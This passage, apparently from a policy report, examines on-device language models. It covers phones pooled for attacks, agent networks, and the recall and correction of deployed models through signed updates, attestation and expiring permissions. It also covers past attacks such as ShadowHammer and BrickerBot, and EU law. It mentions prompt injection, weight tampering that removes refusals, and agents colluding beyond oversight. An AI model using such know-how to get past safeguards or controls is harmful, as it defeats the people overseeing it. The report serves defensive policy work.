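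When a detector fails, people are in much the same position as before they had it, unless they have become less careful. Someone who trusts the phone to catch every scam may stop checking who sent a message, and a bank that relied on the phone's detector might drop some of its own checks. The failure of a single model could cause a catastrophe only if that model were the last safeguard on something very dangerous, and a phone's scam or image detector is not.

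### Pooling the computing power of phones

Volunteers have shown that home devices can do a lot of computing together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the research project Folding@home used 2 million devices to simulate proteins. According to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, the devices reached 2.4 exaFLOPS, or 2.4 billion billion calculations per second, 15 times as many as the world's biggest supercomputer at the time. Gensyn sells services for this kind of computing, so it has an interest in making the approach sound promising.

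That is an average of 1.2 trillion calculations per second for each device. At that rate, the roughly 340 million devices counted earlier as having a language model or being able to run one would together reach about 410 exaFLOPS. If each generated text at 19.1 tokens per second, the speed Android Authority measured for the faster version of Gemini Nano 4, they would produce 6.5 billion tokens per second in total.

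Both figures are upper limits. Folding@home ran on PCs, many of them more powerful than a phone, and the speed for Gemini Nano comes from an expensive recent phone. A typical phone battery stores about 19 watt-hours, so a model that used 5 watts would empty it in under four hours. The phone would also get hot and slow down. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to use phones mostly at night, while they were charging.

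If 1% of the devices took part for six hours a night, together they would still average about 16 million tokens per second over the full day. That is enough to write about 7 billion 200-token scam messages a day, nearly one for each person on Earth. Each phone could write its messages without waiting for the others, so slow connections between them would hardly matter. The attacker would find it much harder to send the messages than to write them.

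Running one large model across many phones is much slower. Fifty phones with 4 gigabytes of space each could hold a model with about 400 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight. Each phone would store a few layers, do its part of the calculation and pass the result to the next. If each step over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, the delay for every token is:

50 × 0.05 seconds = 2.5 seconds

The next token depends on the last one, so the chain has to start again each time.

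| How the phones work | Time for one 500-token answer | Answers completed in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One phone runs a small model | 26 seconds | 1 |
| 50 phones each run a small model | 26 seconds | 50 |
| 50 phones share one large model | 20 minutes 50 seconds | 1 |

The last row leaves out the time the phones spend calculating. The chain also breaks if any phone disconnects. If each of the 50 phones has a 1% chance of disconnecting during the answer, the chance that at least one will is about 39%. Spare phones could take over, and the chain could work on several answers at once, but each answer would still take 20 minutes. A small model could speed this up by predicting several tokens ahead for the large model to check together. If the large model accepted an average of four at a time, the answer would take about five minutes.

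Running many small models separately does not make them as capable as a large one. If a small model had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a certain software flaw on each try, a million independent tries would have a 63% chance of finding it. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their tries are not independent, and if the necessary knowledge is missing from the model, every try may fail. Many poor answers would also be less useful than one reliable answer to someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

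In theory, pooled devices could also train new models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work for the largest models, but that developers using it are unlikely to gather enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a way to train models over ordinary internet connections using spare computing power wherever it is. Its examples are data-centre chips, which are far more useful for training than phones are.

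*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can regulate training more easily when it happens in a few big data centres. If volunteers could train a dangerous model at home, governments would have no central site to inspect. Distributed training has to improve a lot before phones could contribute much, and a criminal group with money can rent servers instead.

### When many agents interact

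Harm could also come from many AI agents (models that act by using other software), even if nobody intends it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that people routinely do) might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this patchwork AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent uses a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then writes the report itself. No agent could have done the whole job alone. They expect such networks to grow because companies prefer cheap specialised agents to an expensive model that can do everything, and because agents now have standard ways to communicate. There might be no clear moment when the network becomes generally capable, so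 people who test each agent separately could miss the change.

The argument is plausible, but the paper has no experiments to support it. It is also weaker for phones, because a patchwork needs agents with different skills, but millions of phones have copies of the same few models. An assistant that works only for its owner also has little contact with other assistants.

A network of agents could also do harm without becoming generally capable. The agents might collude or fail to coordinate, and Tomašev and colleagues note that with so many involved, it would be hard to tell which was responsible. But they could cause a catastrophe only if they controlled something dangerous and people failed to notice or stop them.

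Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping networks of agents in a controlled environment, away from the open internet and important infrastructure, with people checking actions that affect the outside world. They would add tests of individual agents, monitoring and regulation, assuming that these defences mostly fail for different reasons. A company could do this in its own data centre, but it would be much harder with phone assistants, which are useful because they can read their owners' messages, make bookings and operate other apps.

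### The case against catastrophe

Sceptics can point out that the most dangerous capabilities belong to frontier models, which are too large for phones. In Palisade's experiments, a hosted model was the best at breaking into servers, and even the smallest model that copied itself was too big for most phones. Worrying about phones could therefore take attention away from the few companies whose mistakes would matter most.

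Apple and Google also control the software on most phones. They can patch a flaw, restrict what apps may do and stop distributing a malicious app. Unsupported devices outside their control, such as cheap cameras and television boxes, are mostly too weak to run a useful language model. Few devices are therefore both poorly protected and powerful enough to be of much use to an attacker.

The history of botnets also supports the sceptics. The Mirai attacks on Dyn and Deutsche Telekom, both listed in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, caused serious disruption, but the affected websites came back online and Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty and helped the FBI investigate other botnets. Later botnets infected millions more devices, but none is known to have caused a catastrophe.

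A decade without a catastrophe is strong evidence that ordinary criminals are unlikely to cause one, because they need their victims' devices and the internet to keep working to make money. It is weaker evidence about a government at war or a terrorist group, which might want to cause as much damage as possible. It also doesn't rule out a catastrophe that happens about once in 50 years. If the chance were 2% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none in ten years.

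### Better models on old devices

The main reply to the sceptics is that small models keep improving while old devices stay in use. If models on phones lag behind the best hosted models by one to two years, as the limited evidence suggests, some phones sold in 2028 could run models that match the best of late 2026 on at least some tasks. If manufacturers support those phones for five years, the phones will stop receiving patches in 2033, and many people will keep using them.

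By then, hosted models will probably be much better, and so will the defences that companies build with them. An attacker in 2033 would have little reason to want a model from 2028 for its abilities. But someone who takes over an old phone could replace its model with the best one from 2033 that fits in its memory. Palisade's tests showed that a new model can be much better at hacking than an older one of the same size, so the same hardware can become more useful to attackers as models improve.

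This reply weakens the argument that unprotected devices are too weak to matter, but it does not show that they control anything dangerous. A better model on an old phone still could not overload a power grid by itself. It could help an attacker find and take over heaters and car chargers that might overload one, and there would be no provider to stop the attacker by closing an account.

With the devices and models of 2026, a catastrophe of this kind looks unlikely. Of the possibilities above, a coordinated attack on electricity demand has the clearest physical path to very large harm, although the best simulations suggest that it would usually cause only limited power cuts. The attack would use household appliances such as water heaters and car chargers, which people may keep for ten or fifteen years, compared with a few years for many phones.

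## Finding, updating and disabling models already on devices

A company that finds a flaw in the model inside a car charger or a talking toy has to write a fix, work out which products contain the model, reach them and check that the fix took effect. A recall is any measure that corrects, disables or retrieves a product already in users' hands, and it depends on information that several parties hold.

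### The steps of a recall

| Step | Information needed | Who usually has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn of the flaw | Reports of bad behaviour and a way to reproduce it | Users, outside researchers, sometimes attackers |
| Identify affected versions | Which base model, adapter and compression each product uses | The maker and its model supplier |
| Locate devices | Who owns each device and how to reach it | Shops, app accounts, internet providers |
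| Deliver a correction or shut-off | A signing key and a working update channel | The maker or the operating-system company |
| Confirm that it worked | Which version each device now runs | The device, if it reports back |
| Deal with the remainder | Why the other devices did not change | Often nobody |

Small losses at each step of an update add up. Suppose a maker has sold a million toys with a flawed model. Owners have registered 80% of them in its app, 90% of those connect to the internet within a month, and 95% of those install the fix correctly. The fix then reaches 68.4% of the toys, and 316,000 keep the flaw. The maker can't tell how many of those are still in use.

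Samsung went through all these steps in 2016, when it recalled the Galaxy Note7 phone because its battery could overheat. On 9 December, Samsung (2016) announced that owners had returned more than 93% of the recalled phones in the United States. Refunds and the risk of fire contributed to this very good return rate. The same rate for a billion devices would leave up to 70 million in use.

For the remaining phones, Samsung prepared an update that would stop them from charging and from working as phones. It needed the mobile networks to deliver the update, and Verizon refused at first because some owners might need to call for help over the holidays. Verizon agreed on 15 December (Pressman, *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*, 2016) but held the update back until 5 January (Verizon, 2016). Infopackets' *Samsung Note 7 to be Disabled Remotely* gives dates between 27 December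 and 8 January for the other big American networks. Shutting off a phone that could catch fire therefore took about four weeks from announcement to delivery.

### Finding out which model a device has

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to keep a list of every device that uses AI, along with a "model bill of materials", which records where each model came from and which version it is. Devices can keep the list current by reporting a fingerprint of their model, a short number computed from the model file. If any part of the file changes, so does the fingerprint. A device that is often offline can store its reports and send them later.

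An inventory's usefulness is limited by what suppliers disclose. If a toy maker bought its model from a company that had retrained someone else's, the toy maker may not know that a flaw in the original model affects its toys. Models that keep learning after sale would be even harder to track. Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks* points out that different users might then need different patches, and no two devices would have the same fingerprint.

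A hacked device can also report a false version. Attestation is meant to prevent this with cryptographic evidence of what the device is running. As the device starts, a security chip takes the fingerprint of each piece of software. A server sends the device a new random number each time it checks, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the chip. The new number prevents the device from replaying an old answer. The server then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

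Attestation evidence covers only what the chip measured, so it may miss a model that an app downloads later. An attacker who extracts the chip's key can forge the evidence, and many cheap devices have no such chip. Attestation also can't detect a flaw in an approved version. For example, it would have confirmed that iPhones had Apple's genuine model throughout the 160 days when RSAC's prompt injection worked on it.

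Microsoft recommends checking the history of the model as well as the state of the device, because an uncompromised device can load a tampered model and an attacker can control a device that runs a genuine one.

### Updates that attackers cannot forge or reverse

To sign an update, the maker computes the update's fingerprint and encodes it with a private key. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and rejects any update that fails the check.

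An old version with a known flaw has a valid signature too, so an attacker could try to reinstall it. To prevent this, the device keeps a counter that can only go up. If version 7 fixes the flaw, the counter moves to 7 and the device never accepts version 6 again.

Using a version counter to block older firmware conflicts with the advice to keep the old firmware in case the new version fails. Following that advice might have saved LockState's smart locks. A device can do both if it raises the counter only after the new version has started and connected successfully. A language model would need a longer trial, because a bad one still starts and connects.

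Signing fails completely if someone steals the private key. If the maker loses the key or closes down, nobody can sign a repair.

### Permissions that expire

A maker can also design a model to stop unless it regularly gets new permission to run. Microsoft recommends treating the release of weights to a device as a "renewable lease", which ends when the device can no longer show that it is in an approved state. The maker can then withdraw the model by not renewing the lease, without having to find the device.

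The difficulty is choosing how long a permission should last. If each device renews its permission when half the time has gone, every connected device always has at least half its time left.

| Permission lasts | Server failure that every connected device survives | Time until the last copy stops after withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |

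A sensor on a ship that is offline for two months at a time would need a permission that lasts about four months, so a withdrawn model could keep running for that long. Microsoft advises postponing risky operations on disconnected devices until they can be checked again, which is sensible for a factory but awkward for a ship's crew who need the sensor.

After Google's Chromecast certificate expired in March 2025, some owners reported on Google's support forum that they could set up a reset Chromecast by turning their phone's date back to before the expiry, though they still couldn't play anything on it. A permission that expires therefore needs a clock that the owner can't change. It also needs a maker that will still be there to renew it, or a decision in advance about what happens if the maker is gone.

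### Deleting, limiting or blocking a model

Remote deletion removes the model file and can leave the rest of the device working. Chrome already deletes models from computers that no longer meet its conditions. If the model is encrypted, the device can destroy the key, which might be 32 bytes long, instead of overwriting 4 gigabytes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends destroying the key for retired devices and remote wiping for lost or stolen ones. Neither method affects a copy that someone has already decrypted and moved elsewhere, and a wipe command can't reach the device until it connects.

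A reduced mode is less drastic than disabling the device. MacRumors' *Samsung to Cap Note7 Battery Charging at 30% in UK* (2016) reports that Samsung limited Note7 phones in the UK to 30% of their battery capacity. Owners could still make calls but had good reason to return the phone. A talking toy could go back to playing recorded songs, and a phone assistant could keep answering questions but lose the ability to send messages. The maker has to build and test this mode before the product goes on sale. If the device can switch to it on its own, for example after six months without an update, the mode also works offline.

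Network operators can cut off devices without the maker's help. Infopackets reports that New Zealand's mobile networks agreed to cut off service to Note7 phones. An internet provider can also block connections to a vulnerable router or camera. But cutting off a connection doesn't stop an offline toy from giving a child dangerous advice. And if the provider stops one camera by cutting off the whole home, the family's other devices lose their connection too.

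The table compares these techniques for each of the five reasons a model may be unpatchable.

| Technique | No update channel | Support ended | Update not installed | Weights copied | Weights fixed in hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version inventory | Shows which products are affected | Useful if someone maintains it | Shows which devices are behind | Misses the copies | Shows which products are affected |
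| Signed update | No | If the maker issues one more | Once the device installs it | No | Only for filters and adapters in rewritable memory |
| Attestation | Rarely available | Online services can refuse old versions | Online services can refuse old versions | No | Online services can refuse the product |
| Expiring permission | Only with an end date set at the factory | Stops the model when renewals end | Stops the model if renewal requires the update | Whoever has the copy can remove the check | If the surrounding software enforces it |
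| Remote deletion | No | If the maker's servers still run | When the device next connects | No | Can only switch the chip off |
| Reduced mode | If the device can trigger it alone | If the device can trigger it alone | If the device can trigger it alone | No | Yes, by limiting what the model controls |
| Network blocking | For harm that crosses the network | For harm that crosses the network | For harm that crosses the network | Can slow downloads | For harm that crosses the network |

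### Controls outside the model

When weights are built into a chip or copied beyond the developer's reach, the main option left is to limit what the model's output can do. Microsoft proposes that a model should only recommend actions, while a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry them out. This program is ordinary software, so a prompt injection can't override its rules.

In a heating system, the program might allow temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees and no more than four changes an hour. It could also wait a random time before switching a heater on. If a million 1-kilowatt heaters received the same malicious instruction and each waited up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 100 megawatts a minute instead of 1,000 megawatts at once. That would give grid operators time to respond.

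For machinery, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends emergency stops, valves that a spring returns to a safe position, and off switches that do not depend on the AI to work.

These controls suit a chip in a heater because the maker designs the rest of the device, but someone who runs a copied model on a laptop can leave them out. Protection against misuse of copied weights has to come from the services that can block it, such as the bank that checks a payment or the email provider that filters scams.

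### How attackers used ASUS's update system

Any technique that lets a maker repair a billion devices could also let an attacker damage them. The computer maker ASUS installs its Live Update program on most of its PCs to download new software automatically. Between June and November 2018, attackers used it to distribute their own software.

The attackers started with a genuine ASUS updater from 2015 and replaced part of its code without changing the file's size. The altered file had a valid ASUS signature and came from ASUS's own servers, so customers' computers accepted it. The security company Kaspersky, which discovered the attack, could not determine how the attackers got the signature. They had probably copied ASUS's signing certificates or used a machine on its network that had them.

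Once installed, the program read the computer's network hardware addresses, which identify its network adapters, and compared them with a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded a second malicious program from a site the attackers had set up. Otherwise it did almost nothing. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 target addresses from the samples it collected.

Kaspersky found the altered software on the computers of more than 57,000 of its customers. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimates the total at about 500,000 computers, while CNCF's *ShadowHammer*, an entry in a catalogue of similar attacks, says it may have been over a million.

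In June 2018, a user posted a picture on Reddit of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. Another user described a similar update in September, and ASUS suggested a virus scan. Kaspersky did not discover the attack until 29 January 2019, after the attackers had stopped, and it told ASUS within two days.

Cleaning up was also difficult because the two certificates had signed at least 3,000 genuine ASUS files, and revoking them could have made computers distrust those files too. A month after Kaspersky's warning, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the certificates. In late March it released a new version of Live Update with extra checks.

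The attackers wanted to spy on a few hundred computers and left the rest alone, but they could have used the same access to disable all of them. In October 2023, attackers disabled more than 600,000 routers belonging to one American internet provider over 72 hours, according to TechRadar's *This malware botnet bricked over 600,000 routers in coordinated attack*. IT Brew (2024) reports that the provider did not tell the researchers who studied the attack how the attackers got in, so it may not have involved an update system.

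An attack on a model's updates might be harder to detect than the one on ASUS, where Kaspersky could find malicious code by examining the program. Altered weights contain no code, and as Karamat and Chamon's experiment showed, a small change to them can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

### Staged releases, divided keys and public logs

Releasing an update to a few devices first protects the others from obvious failures, such as CrowdStrike's. It would have done less against the ASUS attack. If ASUS had begun with 1% of 500,000 computers, about six of those 5,000 would have been among the 600 targets, and the rest would have shown nothing unusual.

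Delaying an update can still help by giving outsiders time to inspect it. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study for Google, gives the example of XZ Utils, a program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In 2024, somebody discovered a backdoor in the program's newest releases, and the Linux versions that had not yet adopted those releases were not affected.

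A maker can also divide the power to sign updates among several people. For example, it might give keys to five people in different places and have devices accept an update only if at least three of them sign it. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of three or more being stolen that year would be about one in 100,000. The company must also be able to gather three signatures in an emergency. If each person had an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, it would fail about once in 860 attempts.

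Dividing the signing key among several people doesn't help if they all approve a file that someone has already altered. For ordinary software, each signer can build the program from its source code and check that the result matches the file. Retraining a model for each signer is impractical, so the signers would have to compare the file's fingerprint with the training team's records and run their own tests.

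Public update logs make it harder to send an update secretly. The maker adds each update's fingerprint to a public list that allows additions but no changes or deletions, and devices refuse any update that isn't on the list. If ASUS had used such a log, the attackers who stole its key would have had to publish their file's fingerprint, and ASUS could have noticed an update it had never made. A log also makes it harder for a maker, or a government pressuring one, to send a special version to a single person. But a log only reveals bad updates and doesn't block them, so someone has to monitor it and spot them quickly.

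Each of these safeguards delays urgent repairs. A maker could reasonably use a faster process for an update that only switches a feature off, since a mistake would usually do less harm. The faster process would be wrong for a device that people need to stay alive.

### Japan's search for vulnerable devices

When makers and owners do nothing, a government may step in. Japan's NOTICE programme, which began in February 2019, looks for vulnerable routers, cameras and similar devices across the country. A change in the law allowed NICT, a national research institute, to try logging in to strangers' devices with easily guessed passwords, which would normally count as hacking.

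*The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025) describes how NOTICE works. NICT tries the addresses of participating internet providers, identifies the type of device that answers, and tests about 600 username and password combinations. If one works, NICT leaves the device unchanged and tells the provider, which warns the customer.

Eto (2025) reports in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* that the programme covered 125 million addresses in April 2025 and found 14,667 devices with weak passwords and 4,119 with serious firmware flaws.

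The warnings have had a modest effect. For the two login methods that NICT has tested the longest, the number of devices needing a warning fell by 32%, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023. New vulnerable devices kept appearing, so the number of repairs was probably larger than this decrease. But some old devices would have gone out of use even without a warning.

*IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026) gives one reason for the slow progress. In a study of how people react to the warning emails, only 5% of participants picked out the warning as something that concerned them. About half of the others hadn't noticed it, and 89% of those who had noticed took it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. So only about one in ten participants noticed the warning and didn't dismiss it. Providers also told NICT that they can't send warnings about devices that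 have no remedy, which rules out many of the devices that most need one.

NOTICE got much better results when one company could act for all the users. In March 2022 it found more than 4,000 identical modems with bad password settings, all managed by one internet provider, and the provider had updated them by early May. In 2024 a provider serving apartment buildings blocked outside access to a vulnerable model of router built into the walls. The number of these routers that NICT could reach fell from 13,939 in May to 1,295 in June, although the routers still had the flaw.

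Finding the responsible company can take years. NICT noticed some devices with weak passwords when the programme began but couldn't tell what they were. After malware infected them, NICT traced the firm that had installed them and learned that they were flow meters. The firm then fixed them all. Eto compares the devices that remain after such efforts to snow that stays on the ground all winter.

NOTICE is also limited because, as of June 2025, its search for infected devices covered only Mirai. NICT found that in 2025, devices infected with other malware outnumbered those with Mirai worldwide, and JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) describes similar growth in Japan, mostly from foreign-made video recorders. Scanning from outside would be even less useful for finding a flawed language model, because the model a toy runs isn't visible from the internet.

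A service that asks permission first avoids the objection to logging in to people's devices without it, but reaches far fewer devices. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese website that scans a visitor's home devices on request. In a little over two years, 114,747 people used the site, and it told 417 of them that they had a vulnerable device.

### Removing malware with a court's permission

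American authorities have gone further and changed the contents of people's computers. PlugX is a malicious program that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal information. In September 2023 the French company Sekoia found the server that controlled one version of it, and by July 2024 French police had taken over the hackers' infrastructure, as Courthouse News reports. PlugX had a command to delete itself, so the police could remove it from infected computers by sending that command.

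The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025) explains that the FBI first tested the command to delete the PlugX malware to make sure it did not damage anything else or collect the contents of people's files. A court then issued nine warrants, starting in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

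According to The Record, the authorities kept the operation secret until January, so many owners learned of it only afterwards, from their internet providers. The FBI still advised people to use antivirus software and install updates to prevent another infection.

This is a good precedent for removing something that no owner wants, but it would be harder to justify doing the same to a language model that people chose to install and still use. The removal also worked because the program responded to a delete command, which an open-weight model file cannot do. "Legal duties to support, correct and recall" covers who may order such measures.

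### BrickerBot

In November 2016, soon after the Mirai attacks, an anonymous hacker known as Janit0r released BrickerBot without asking a court for permission. It broke into vulnerable devices so that criminals couldn't use them. Like Mirai, it relied partly on factory passwords, according to ICS-CERT, a US government team that warned about threats to industrial systems. Janit0r said that BrickerBot first tried to secure a device without damaging it and that destroying it was "plan B", Silicon UK reports. It destroyed devices by overwriting their firmware.

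He claimed to have disabled 200,000 devices by January 2017, more than 2 million by late April and over 10 million by the time he retired in December. Nobody has confirmed these numbers. The security company F5 had noticed a lull in attacks on connected devices that year and thought BrickerBot might be one cause, but it lacked the data to confirm this. F5 also noted that an owner might replace a ruined device with one that was just as insecure.

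This harmed the people who lost their devices. On 10 April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost their internet and telephone connections. Janit0r said BrickerBot was active on its network at the time, and *US ISP Goes Down as Two Malware Families Go to War* (Dissent, 2017) relays a report that the likely cause was two malicious programs competing for the same modems. Some customers waited until 22 April for a new modem (Loeb, 2017). Anyone without a mobile phone who needed to call an ambulance in those 12 days would have been in danger.

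### Privacy, repair and devices people depend on

A recall is easiest if the maker knows who owns every device and what is running on it, but keeping such a record is itself a risk. The maker can collect less data by publishing a list of flawed versions for each device to check itself against. The devices could then send back anonymous totals. The maker would know roughly how many devices still had the flaw, but not who owned them, so it couldn't write to the owners.

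Remote control also gives makers power over devices that other people own. A maker that can shut off a dangerous model can also shut off a good one to sell a replacement. A device that accepts only software signed by its maker blocks attackers, but it also blocks the owner, repair shops and volunteers who might have fixed it after support ended. One compromise is a physical switch inside the device that lets the owner install other software, since an attacker on the internet can't press it. Publishing the maker's private key when support ends would be worse, because attackers could then sign updates for every device still in use.

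The strongest objection to remote shut-off concerns medical and safety devices. Suppose a million older people wear fall detectors and have 1,000 serious falls a day between them. The detectors normally miss 50 of these falls, but a flaw in their model raises that to 200. Switching off all the detectors would leave all 1,000 falls undetected. It would be better to leave them on, warn the wearers and send a correction, unless the flaw also caused some other harm.

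A simpler alarm that doesn't use the model, such as a button, would reduce the harm from switching off the model. But if wearers could press it after only 600 of the 1,000 daily falls, 400 people a day would still go without help, twice as many as the faulty detector misses. A maker can safely turn off a flawed model only if the fallback works better, so it needs to measure both before selling the device.

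## Legal duties to support, correct and recall

Until recently, makers of cheap connected devices could usually decide how long to keep repairing them. The European Union has passed the broadest laws to change this, but many of the duties have not taken effect yet.

| Date | What begins in the EU |
| --- | --- |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are using |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent |
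| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for countries to adopt new rules on liability for defective products, including software |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Makers must support and patch connected products |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

### Five years of updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network, including toys and baby monitors. A maker must set a support period that matches how long people are likely to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. A water heater that should last 12 years would need about 12 years of support. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, so a toy that spent three years in a cupboard can still get the updates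 it missed.

Makers also have to tell customers, before they buy, the month and year when support ends. Very few of the product pages in the FTC's survey gave this date. Where automatic security updates suit the product, the maker has to switch them on by default and let the owner postpone them or opt out. It should send security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Apple fixed its prompt-injection flaw in the same release that changed the model, though with a language model the fix and the change may be hard to separate.

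A software maker can stop patching old versions if users can move to the newest one for free and without buying new hardware. A new model that runs only on the latest processors would not meet that condition, so the maker would have to keep patching the old one.

These duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They do not apply to a camera sold before then unless someone substantially modifies it later. Makers will therefore never be legally required to provide five years of patches for most of the devices in people's homes in December 2026. For newer devices, a maker that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

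### Reporting within a day

The reporting duty has already begun, and according to Jones Day (2026), another law firm, it covers products put on sale before December 2027. When a maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell the affected users, and the response team can do so if the maker doesn't.

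The duty to report does not cover a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. RSAC found no evidence that criminals had used its attack on Apple's model, so under these rules Apple could still have spent 160 days on the repair without reporting anything. The maker must also know about the attack, and a company that receives no information from its devices may not find out that someone is feeding malicious instructions to their models.

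### Whether weights are part of the product

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so a file of weights, which is mostly a long list of numbers, may not count as software. This probably makes no difference for a model built into a device, because the Act requires makers to deal with flaws in a product "including its components", and a talking toy's weights are a part it needs in order to talk.

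A model that a company offers as a separate download is harder to classify. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's guidance treats software as a product if it runs on the user's side, but not if the user only reaches it over a network. By that test, an on-device model looks more like a product than a hosted one does. The guidance is not binding, and Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may later explain how the act fits with the EU's AI Act.

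A hosted model can still fall under the rules if the device maker developed it, or had it developed, and the device needs it to work. If the toy maker buys access to another company's general-purpose model, the rules probably don't cover that model. The same toy could therefore have clearer legal protection if it runs a weak model itself than if it uses a strong one in another company's data centre.

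The act also leaves out some dangerous faults, because it deals only with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. If a toy tells a child to drink cleaning fluid and no attacker is involved, toy safety law applies instead.

Developers who give software away without making money from it are mostly exempt. The European Union puts lighter duties on "stewards", organisations that provide lasting support for free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not have to provide five years of patches. Software counts as open-source only if its source code is openly shared and its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so their developers may not qualify for the exemption or the lighter duties.

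### Which small models the AI Act reaches

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify models mainly by the number of calculations used to train them. For example, a model that can generate text and was trained with more than 10²³ calculations normally counts as general-purpose. If training took more than 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must test for serious dangers and reduce them.

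For most language models, a good estimate is:

training calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The table assumes 15 trillion tokens and a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

| Parameters | Training calculations | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 4.5 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| 4 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| 27 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
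| 120 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

A phone-sized model falls below the upper threshold by a factor of about 28. A developer would have to train a 4-billion-parameter model on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach it. The formula also doesn't count how much a small model learned from a larger one by distillation, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

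The lower threshold is only a guide. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the guidelines as treating smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing a systemic risk. The criteria, listed in Springlex's *Annex XIII*, include how many businesses and registered users have the model. These criteria would fit a model on hundreds of millions of phones, except that people don't usually register to use a model that came with their phone.

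A company that adapts someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the changes are significant. Freshfields, also a law firm, explains that the Commission assumes they are when the extra training takes more than a third of the calculations used to train the original model. For the 4-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²³ calculations. Training an adapter once through 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, a millionth as many. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards can take just as few, so the rule is a poor way to catch dangerous changes.

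### Ordering a recall

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power covers small models as well as those with systemic risk, and a provider that ignores the request can be fined. European Union rules from 2026 also let the Commission demand access to a model's weights so that it can evaluate the model.

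The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fail. Google could comply with a recall by having Chrome delete the model, but the developer of an open-weight model could only take down its own download page.

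Rules are stricter for high-risk AI systems, which include those used to choose job applicants and some safety parts of regulated products. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the law must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*. Few phone assistants or talking toys are likely to count as high-risk, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear that AI meant only for convenience or assistance is not a safety part.

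The same law delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. It also keeps an exemption for systems already on the market when the duties begin, so a hiring program sold in November 2027 would not have to comply unless its design changed significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old model in place, when a law about correcting flaws should encourage it to fix the model.

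The EU recognises that some providers can't fix a model after release. In its explanation of the new ban on AI systems that create sexual images without consent, it expects providers to correct safeguards that people have got around, but only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source. A provider that keeps control of its system by offering it through a website could also monitor misuse. This approach is realistic, but it means the EU expects least from the developers whose mistakes are hardest to undo.

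### Paying for harm from a missing update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that anyone was careless. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

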